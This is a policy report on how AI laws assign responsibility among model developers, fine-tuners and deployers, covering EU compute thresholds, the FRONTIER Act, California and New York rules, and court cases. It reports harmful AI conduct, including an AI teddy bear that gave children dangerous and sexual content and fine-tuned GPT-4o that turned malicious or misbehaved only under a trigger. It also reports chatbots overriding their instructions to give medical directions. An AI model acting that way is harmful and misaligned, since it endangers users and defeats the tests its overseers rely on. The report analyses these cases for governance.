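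The list is much better as a guide to companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all appear on it, so a regulator that started from the threshold would have found the maker of o4-mini through its larger models. That supports using the threshold as a first filter, provided the regulator can then examine the company's other models. The Commission can in principle, because it can designate a model below the threshold, but New York's definition of a frontier model has no such exception.

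Outsiders cannot check training compute figures as easily as the defenders suggest. Epoch AI gives no numerical estimate for eight of its 33 models. Where it infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put the model in the worked example on either side of the threshold. A regulator that can demand a developer's records can check the figures more easily.

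Meyers and colleagues expect the EU's compute threshold to matter less over time. The threshold let the Commission start work without a long argument over criteria. Since few companies make models that could pose systemic risks, officials should eventually know them well enough to judge each model on better evidence than compute.

### Rules based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, in which characteristics of the company trigger the rules. Their sample text covers any firm that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this approach to banking regulation. A regulator can approve a medicine as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory. But a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank fails to manage risk, so regulators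 supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them.

A trigger based on company spending would have covered o1-mini, whatever the model's size, if OpenAI's spending was above the limit. It also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or deploying. Rules for the company can also directly address risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the safety tests.

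US law has already moved partly away from using training compute to identify the models that matter. New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test. The most detailed version of this shift is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three tiers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the duties for each, which include those of the tiers below it.

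| Tier | Has trained a model above 10^26? | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Yes | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; hire an independent auditor every year |
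| Very large | Yes | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a licensed outside body continuing access to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

The bill is a hybrid, because a company must have trained a model above 10^26 before its revenue or spending matters. A company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models would have no duties. Even for a covered company, the published plan and the reports on new models have to cover only frontier models. A successor to o1-mini could fall outside both duties even if its maker were in the top tier. The bill therefore loses one of the main advantages that Ball and Ramakrishnan claim for regulating companies, although they describe hybrids as a sensible intermediate step.

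The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds for its tiers but not lower them. The department could exempt ageing models as training became cheaper, but it would have to go back to Congress to extend the law to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

The bill had not become law by autumn. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

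### Objections to company triggers

A developer might split itself into several companies, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates, but it describes only control "through an intermediary", which read literally leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. New York's law covers companies that control each other "directly or indirectly". The gap in the federal bill looks like a drafting slip that Congress could easily correct.

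Contracts between independent companies are harder to deal with. Circle funds Coinbase's stablecoin rewards without owning the exchange. An AI developer could similarly leave expensive work to a partner it does not control, and the partner's spending would not count towards the developer's total.

Small but capable firms are a more serious difficulty. Meyers and colleagues cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models performed very well at relatively low cost, partly by building on other developers' work. A firm like that might never spend enough to trigger rules based on spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They have no good answer for the remaining models beyond spending heavily to make critical infrastructure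 harder to attack. Strict limits on who may own or use a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

Revenue tests leave out some large developers as well. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model above 10^26 operations but sells nothing. It would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's limit if it spent more than $1 billion in a year. Under the FRONTIER Act it would stay in the lowest tier, because a large developer must have more than $50 million in revenue as well as the spending. California and New York would not count it as large either. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford an audit, but a poor measure of what its model can do.

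A company trigger can bind the original developer of an open-weight model before release, but it does not reach the thousands of people who may cheaply fine-tune the model afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act is unclear about people who modify someone else's model. Its compute total includes the original training run plus whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it doesn't specify whether the original run still counts when someone else carried it out. If it does, a student who fine-tunes a large open-weight model for an afternoon could become a frontier developer and have to publish a report on the result. Otherwise, someone who removes the model's safety training would have no duties under the bill. The EU's guidelines do set a threshold, treating modifiers as providers of a new model if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

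## Who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified?

The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether a student who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a developer. The EU uses a numerical test, and very few modifiers take on any duties under it. Researchers have proposed several ways to cover more modifiers, but all of these work less well for open-weight models.

### The one-third rule

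The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act's preamble acknowledges that someone else may fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that person becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

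Take a model that its developer trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The line for modifiers is:

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A company that fine-tunes this model with 1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about one thirty-third of the threshold. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute.

The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. In the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, the number of parameters *N* is the same before and after fine-tuning, so the rule roughly compares amounts of data. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion to become a provider. The company that makes the doctors' notes software might fine-tune on 5,000 consultations of about 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. It would need 500,000 times as much data to reach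 the threshold.

Many developers keep their training compute secret. A modifier that does not know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed line instead.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Line for becoming a provider |
|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train | 10^25 FLOP |
| It poses systemic risk, but its compute is unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold |
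| It is general-purpose without systemic risk, and its compute is unknown | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the general-purpose threshold |

The fixed thresholds are usually stricter than the one based on the original model's actual compute. A company that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying the example model would be a provider if it could not work out the original compute, but not if the developer had disclosed it, even though the modified model would be equally dangerous in both cases.

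### What the rule lets through

A company that modifies a model normally has none of the Act's duties for models if its training uses less than a third of the original compute. But small amounts of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Betley's team made GPT-4o malicious on unrelated subjects by training it on 6,000 examples of flawed code. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, gives the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. It would normally have none of these duties if it stayed below the threshold. System prompts, filters and scaffolding need no training, so a company that uses only these can never reach the threshold, however much they change the product.

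The European Commission could still treat a dangerous modification that used little compute as significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative. The guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this answer would have good reason to think a modification using less compute was exempt.

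The final guidelines also omit a safeguard from the Commission's consultation draft. Hacker and Holweg explain that the draft would have treated a modifier as a provider if its compute, added to the original developer's, first took the model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute. Under the final version, neither company would normally have to assess the modified model for systemic risk. Several companies could therefore build a very capable model in stages without any of them reaching the threshold.

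### The duties, and the original developer's own changes

A modifier that crosses the threshold has lighter duties than the original developer. According to the European Commission, the modifier's technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data only have to cover the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

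A modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A modifier that knows little about how the original developer trained the model could find these duties hard to meet.

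The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Any later training by that developer, or by someone acting for it, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release and however much compute it uses. The developer doesn't have to start again after each round of training, but it must keep the model's documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continue to assess the risks.

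As a result, the same change can have a different legal status depending on who makes it. If the developer of a systemic-risk model makes it more flattering with a small update, the developer's duty to assess risk covers that update. A customer who downloads the model and makes the same change has no such duty, and the developer may never see the result.

Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify. A medical notes company might upload its examples to the developer's platform, and the developer's computers would then train and store the altered model. The Commission decides case by case who has modified such a model, and control of the parameters may be an important factor. That factor would often favor treating the developer as the modifier. The developer can test the altered model and shut it down, but it may not know what makes a good medical note.

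### Why the Commission set the line so high

The European Commission wanted the great majority of companies to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Complying with the Act could easily cost a small company more than the fine-tuning, and most fine-tuned models do something harmless.

In the guidelines, the European Commission also argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the line will change the model's systemic risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and cover them in its own assessment. The experiments on fine-tuning cast doubt on that, since the researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. The argument also doesn't apply to models without systemic risk, whose developers have no duty to assess it.

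The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently cross the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and it may change its approach as the technology and the market develop. For now, the rule mainly applies to companies that do almost as much training as a developer would. These companies are the modifiers most able to comply but may not be the most likely to cause harm.

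### Three ways to assign responsibility

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches.

| Approach | Example | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Test the modified model and report incidents | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | Thousands of firms to supervise, many of them small and short of information about the original model |
| Regulate original developers | Vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and withdraw access | Few firms to supervise, and many already do some of this | Developers cannot predict every change and may forbid useful ones |
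| Clarify liability law or publish guidance | Explain what reasonable care requires of a modifier | No new regulator or licensing system | Courts act after the harm, and firms can ignore guidance |

The main argument against regulating modifiers directly is that there are so many of them. The model hub Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, and many seemed to be altered versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Small companies might leave the market because compliance costs too much, or ignore the rules because they do not expect anyone to check.

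Regulating only the original developers has less obvious drawbacks. A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes has a reason to monitor those customers closely, perhaps by storing their conversations for long periods. It can also cite safety to justify restricting competitors. And it could avoid a ban on training with certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning, unless the law took into account who controlled the subsidiary.

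Williams and colleagues also looked for actual harm from modified models and, writing in March 2025, found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm, and that news reports of misuse usually don't mention whether anyone had altered the model. They think it plausible that people made some pornographic deepfakes with modified image models, but could not confirm it. The scarcity could therefore mean that there was little harm, or that nobody could trace it. It was a good reason not to impose heavy duties on every modifier, but it did not justify ending the search for harm.

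Because of this uncertainty, they recommend that governments publish guidance at once, and that any law for original developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should then investigate whether altered models are involved in harmful incidents, and regulate some modifiers if the evidence justifies it.

For that last step, they sketch a test that depends much less on compute than the Commission's. It would apply only to those who modify models the law already covers. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe it might have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Heavy use of compute would be one such reason, and they suggest an initial figure of perhaps 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24, so the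 example modification, at 3 × 10^23, would still fall below it. But if its purpose was to remove the model's refusals, the modifier would have to register with the regulator and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

This test's weakness is that it relies on what the modifier knows. A company that damages a model's safety training by accident has not knowingly altered it, so the company might have no duties unless the original developer had warned that this kind of fine-tuning was dangerous.

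### Federated compliance

Hacker and Holweg try to cover accidental damage as well. They would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured review of who might be harmed and how. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible faults by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk.

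The scan would also cover changes that involve no training. Many products, for example, look up documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. The scan would usually find nothing serious if the documents come from an ordinary company archive, but it might if they come from a nuclear regulator. Hacker and Holweg would not use the rules for models to deal with every danger. In one of their examples, an assistant for factory maintenance relies on an outdated manual and a worker is hurt. The fault is in the choice of documents, and tests of the model would not find it, so they leave the case to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems.

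They would also replace the current all-or-nothing choice with intermediate duties. A company that made a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change, while one that made a minor modification would have to carry out the scan and keep records. Small firms could use templates and follow established codes of conduct, but would remain fully liable for any damage.

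Under an approach called *federated compliance*, the original developer and the modifier divide the testing. The developer tests its model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results. The modifier repeats those tests on its own version, looks for differences, and then tests that version in the setting where people will use it. Suppose an insurer's chatbot treats some groups of applicants unfairly. If the original model does the same, its developer is responsible. If only the modified version does, the cause is probably the insurer's training data.

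This comparison requires a copy of the original model, which the developer may have replaced or withdrawn by the time someone complains. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers could deposit reference copies. If a developer did not deposit one, a new law could let courts presume that its original model was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. The developer could show its evidence to a neutral third party without publishing the model. Hacker and Holweg also suggest encouraging modifiers to register the main features of their versions.

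The proposal fits the evidence that a product's behaviour depends on several layers, and it assigns each company the tests it is best placed to run. But before-and-after tests can miss a fault that appears only in particular conditions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o partly on insecure code, and the resulting model would have passed these tests because it misbehaved mainly when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template.

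Rare faults cause a similar problem. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester would need many more to show that the modified version makes the mistake more often than the original. A large developer can test that many answers for a few important risks, but the notes company may struggle to do so if a doctor has to check every answer.

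### Who pays for the damage?

Companies with no duties under the AI Act can still be liable for harm, and Hacker and Holweg would use the same comparison to decide who is liable. The modifier alone would be liable if the original model does not produce the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, and the original developer would be liable if it does. If the modification makes an existing fault worse, a court may hold both companies liable for the whole loss, so the victim can claim all of it from either one and leave them to divide the cost.

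The victim's chances of compensation also depend on the type of harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. It treats a company that substantially modifies a product as a manufacturer, and it makes some defects in AI products easier to prove. Other harms, such as defamation by a fine-tuned chatbot, fall under national law, where victims usually have to prove fault themselves. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to help these victims, but withdrew it.

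Courts can also require a company to act once it knows about a problem. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box if it did nothing after someone complained. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to developers and modifiers of AI models. This works well when a company runs the model on its own computers, because it can add a filter or change the system prompt, but it does little when the company has already given the model away.

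### Open-weight models

Once a developer has released a model's parameters, it cannot vet the people who fine-tune the model, monitor what they do or withdraw their access. Williams and colleagues accept that many of their proposed duties for original developers would be impractical for open models. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

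Openness helps in other respects. A modifier who has the model's parameters can examine and repair it more thoroughly than one who works through an API. Anyone can also keep a copy of the original, so the comparison that Hacker and Holweg propose doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation.

The comparison gives a questionable result when someone removes an open model's safety training. Suppose the original model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the modified version explains it correctly. Only the modified version produces the harmful output, so the comparison would make the modifier solely liable. Yet the modifier changed only the model's tendency to refuse. Its knowledge of chemistry came from the original developer, who could have foreseen this change because researchers have shown that removing refusals is cheap. Hacker and Holweg note that a developer may be liable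 for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse, but how much an open-weight developer must do is still unsettled.

The modifier may also be anonymous or unable to pay. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model is usually not liable under it. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a product and sells it can still be liable for the model's defects.

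California's SB 1047 would have made original developers answer for more of what modifiers did. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, that compute threshold is close to the EU's, which is one third of the original's training compute. The bill differed more from the EU guidelines in how it treated modifications below its thresholds. It classed them as "derivatives" of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a catastrophe. The EU guidelines contain no general duty of care for versions made by others. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down covered only the copies they still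 controlled.

Supporters of open-source AI objected that no developer can take care over thousands of changes it will never see. Someone might modify a model years after its release, using data and techniques that did not exist at the time. The developer could not estimate its liability, and an insurer would struggle to price it. The only safe response would be to keep the parameters private, so a law could have much the same effect as a ban on open models without containing one.

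Much would be lost if only closed models remained. A hospital can run an open-weight scribe on its own computers, so patients' conversations never leave the building. Researchers can study a model's internal activity, as Zhang and colleagues did to learn why fine-tuning goes wrong. Small companies can adapt a model without depending on a supplier that may raise its prices or withdraw the product. Without open models, a few companies would decide which modifications everyone else could make, and their mistakes would affect all of their customers at once. People who raise this objection can accept that some modifiers will do damage and still think that the law should pursue those modifiers.

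Much of the industry shares the concern. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes an open letter that the chip company Nvidia organised in July 2026, when the US government was considering limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it came out, but Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, had not signed by the end of the month. These companies all have commercial interests in the outcome. For example, Nvidia sells chips to the many organisations that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

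EU law already favours open models to some extent. The European Commission exempts freely licensed models from most documentation duties because they support research and are fairly transparent, but withdraws the exemption if a model poses systemic risk. Some developers forbid the use of their models in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway becomes the model's provider, even if it did no training.

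The objection is strongest against a duty to control every later version of a model, and weaker against a duty to test, before release, the versions that modifiers could easily make. A developer can remove the safety training from its own model, fine-tune it on dangerous subjects, connect it to tools and measure what it can then do. If the model without its safety training could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would know before deciding whether to release it. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers identify the modifications most likely to create unacceptable risks, and they would consider exempting modifiers if the model proved incapable of serious harm even without its safeguards.

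This would limit the original developer's responsibility to a few extreme dangers that it can test for. It would do little about fraud or sexual deepfakes, which need no exceptional capability and depend more on the people who modify, distribute and use the models. Tests before release can also underestimate a model's eventual capabilities, because modifiers may later give it better tools and scaffolding. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety margin for such improvements. The developer of an open-weight model cannot increase that margin after release.

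## Who is responsible when the model's maker, the product's seller and its user are different parties?

Companies that sell API wrappers do not train models, so rules based on training compute do not apply to them. If such a product harms someone, a law could assign responsibility to the model's maker, the product's seller or the organisation that used the product. American laws have assigned it to each of these parties in different cases, and not always to the one best able to prevent the harm.

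### FoloToy's teddy bear

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of four AI toys. One was Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99. The bear has a microphone, speaker and internet connection, and at the time it used OpenAI's GPT-4o for its replies.

Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags and explained how to light a match, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. When the testers brought up "kink", AFP reports, the bear discussed it in detail and asked about the user's own sexual preferences. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it also explained sex positions. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) notes that the testers did not expect children to use the word "kink" or to ask an adult's follow-up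 questions, but were surprised that the bear kept introducing new explicit subjects. The tests therefore show what the bear could say, but not how often children heard it.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access within days. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its ban on endangering or sexualising minors applies to "every developer using our API". FoloToy took the bear off sale for a safety review and began selling it again later that month. AFP later found that FoloToy's website named a new supplier, Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI could withdraw its model, but it could not remove the bear from the market or make FoloToy write better filters.

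| Party | What it controlled | American rules that applied in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's training, and FoloToy's access to it | No specific law on supplying a model for a toy |
| FoloToy | Instructions, filters, choice of model, marketing | Toy safety law, mainly on physical hazards; children's privacy law; the general ban on deceptive trade practices; OpenAI's usage policy, by contract |
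| Parents | Whether to buy the bear and how closely to supervise it | None |

Only OpenAI's usage policy clearly addressed what the bear talked about. A supplier can enforce such a policy faster than most regulators can act, but it also chooses when to enforce it. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after outsiders had tested the bear. Parents have no right to enforce the policy. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told CNN that AI toys were "still practically unregulated". The EU has since adopted a toy safety regulation that requires manufacturers to consider children's mental health, but it will not apply until August 2030.

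### California's duty on the operator

California's companion chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), puts duties on the company in FoloToy's position. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The duties fall on the "operator", which Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. A company that offers a chatbot built on another firm's model can therefore be an operator, while the model's supplier is one only if it also offers such a chatbot.

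An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue.

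These duties mostly suit the operator, which writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and can usually see the conversations. But operators that deploy someone else's chatbot will probably have to negotiate with the vendor over records, and perhaps amend their contracts, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

A law can bind the right party and still require too little of it, as the Kumma case shows. The law would probably cover a talking bear sold as a child's companion, because its exclusion for stand-alone devices, such as voice assistants, applies only to those that do not sustain a relationship. But directions for finding matches would not break the rules on suicide unless the conversation concerned self-harm. The rule on explicit images would not cover a spoken explanation of sex positions, and explaining them is different from telling a child to try them. The law's sponsor,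 Senator Steve Padilla, proposed a wider duty in 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, operators would have to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors or helping to exchange it.

### The claims against Google

A duty on the operator leaves open whether its suppliers must also pay for harm. One of the first American courts to consider this question did so in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after spending months talking with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual.

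Google did not sell the app, but Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model while working at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud computing. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the model and brought the founders back. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

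In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, allowed almost all of the claims to proceed. At that stage, a court assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The judge found two ways in which Google might be liable.

- **As the maker of a component.** Under Florida law, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.
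- **For aiding and abetting.** The supplier must actually know of the wrongdoing and give substantial help. Routine business services are not enough, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and that its own staff had studied the dangers of the earlier model.

The judge also allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas in the conversations. The companies argued that the American constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case, but the judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

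This reasoning would not automatically make OpenAI liable for Kumma. The judge accepted that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. She also contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car seat maker in another case, which had worked with the car company on the design but had not substantially participated in fitting the seats into the car. Selling standard API access to a toy company looks more like the seat maker's role. A family could still argue that the model itself was the defective part, but OpenAI could reply that better instructions and filters from the toy maker would have made the toy safe.

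Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, and did not disclose the terms. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app caused Sewell's death. Other courts can follow the 2025 ruling but do not have to.

### When the maker decides what a product is for

In medicine, a product's legal status often depends on what its maker says about it. American law defines a medical device as something "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Makers of general chatbots usually state that their products are not for medical advice, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not regulated these chatbots as devices. England's rules for medical scribes also depend on intended purpose, but relying on it is a bigger problem with general chatbots because people can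 ask them about any illness.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether chatbots stay on the unregulated side of this boundary. Drawing on FDA guidance, they instructed GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a health professional's judgement but not to issue specific directions, especially in an emergency. They then asked for advice on preventive care and on five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request.

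| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, short instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, instructions with 48 examples from the FDA | 68% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rate for ordinary emergency requests. Llama-3's zero rate for preventive care is based only on its final answers. In four cases with the short instructions, it began to give device-like advice and then replaced the text with a refusal, which suggests that a separate filter was active.

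So a maker's disclaimer, or even a direct instruction in the prompt, may not control what a chatbot does. The experiment used only two models, both from 2024, and the researchers judged the answers against non-binding guidance. It also measured whether the advice resembled a device's output, not whether it hurt patients. Weissman and colleagues considered all of the advice clinically appropriate, but that is hard to accept for Llama-3, which recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose in their own list of selected answers. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

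But refusing to answer can be dangerous too. GPT-4 told users to give adrenaline for anaphylaxis and naloxone for an overdose, both of which a trained bystander should give. If the FDA treated every specific instruction as proof that a chatbot was an unapproved device, companies might block first aid advice along with bad diagnoses.

The FDA still starts with a product's intended use. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software. It no longer plans to enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, provided the clinician can review the reasons and the software meets the other conditions. Congress limited this exemption to tools for health professionals, so software intended to diagnose or treat patients directly can still be a device. In practice, general chatbots with disclaimers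 have stayed outside device regulation, even when patients ask them for a diagnosis.

That month OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use does include diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care, and that the FDA should be obliged to step in. Existing law gives their argument some support, because the FDA can infer a product's purpose from its advertising and design as well as its label, so a disclaimer is not conclusive. But under the agency's rules, a company's knowledge that doctors use its device for an unapproved purpose does not by itself show that the company intended that use.

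The case for relying on intended purpose is that suppliers need to know their duties before they sell anything. A maker of kitchen knives does not become a maker of surgical instruments because someone uses a knife in an operation. The analogy is weaker when the company can see what its customers ask and has designed a product for health questions. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA could authorise a model for "generalized" decision support, or assess the company rather than each use. They admit that nobody yet knows how best to test a device with such a broad purpose. A company's duties could also depend on its conduct, such as whether it promotes a chatbot for medical use.

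### New York's duty on the employer

New York City's law on hiring software instead puts its duties on the buyer. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

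An independent auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each race and sex by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may still be breaking discrimination law.

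Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a wider search for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, while more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

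These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. Some applicant-tracking software does not score anyone, and an employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially assists" a decision. Two employers can use the same tool, but only the one that gives its score more weight than any other factor has to publish an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

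Most employers lease these tools from vendors, which train and maintain the underlying models. An employer can stop using a biased tool or give its score less weight, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The employer's auditor may not have access to the training data or the software's internal workings. The drafters still had a legal reason for choosing employers, because the city can regulate companies that hire people there but has little power over a software company based elsewhere.

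Moving the whole duty to vendors would create a different problem, because vendors can pool data from several customers, and the combined result may hide what happens at one of them. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool for different jobs.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 1.00 |
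| Both together | 100 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 0.85 |

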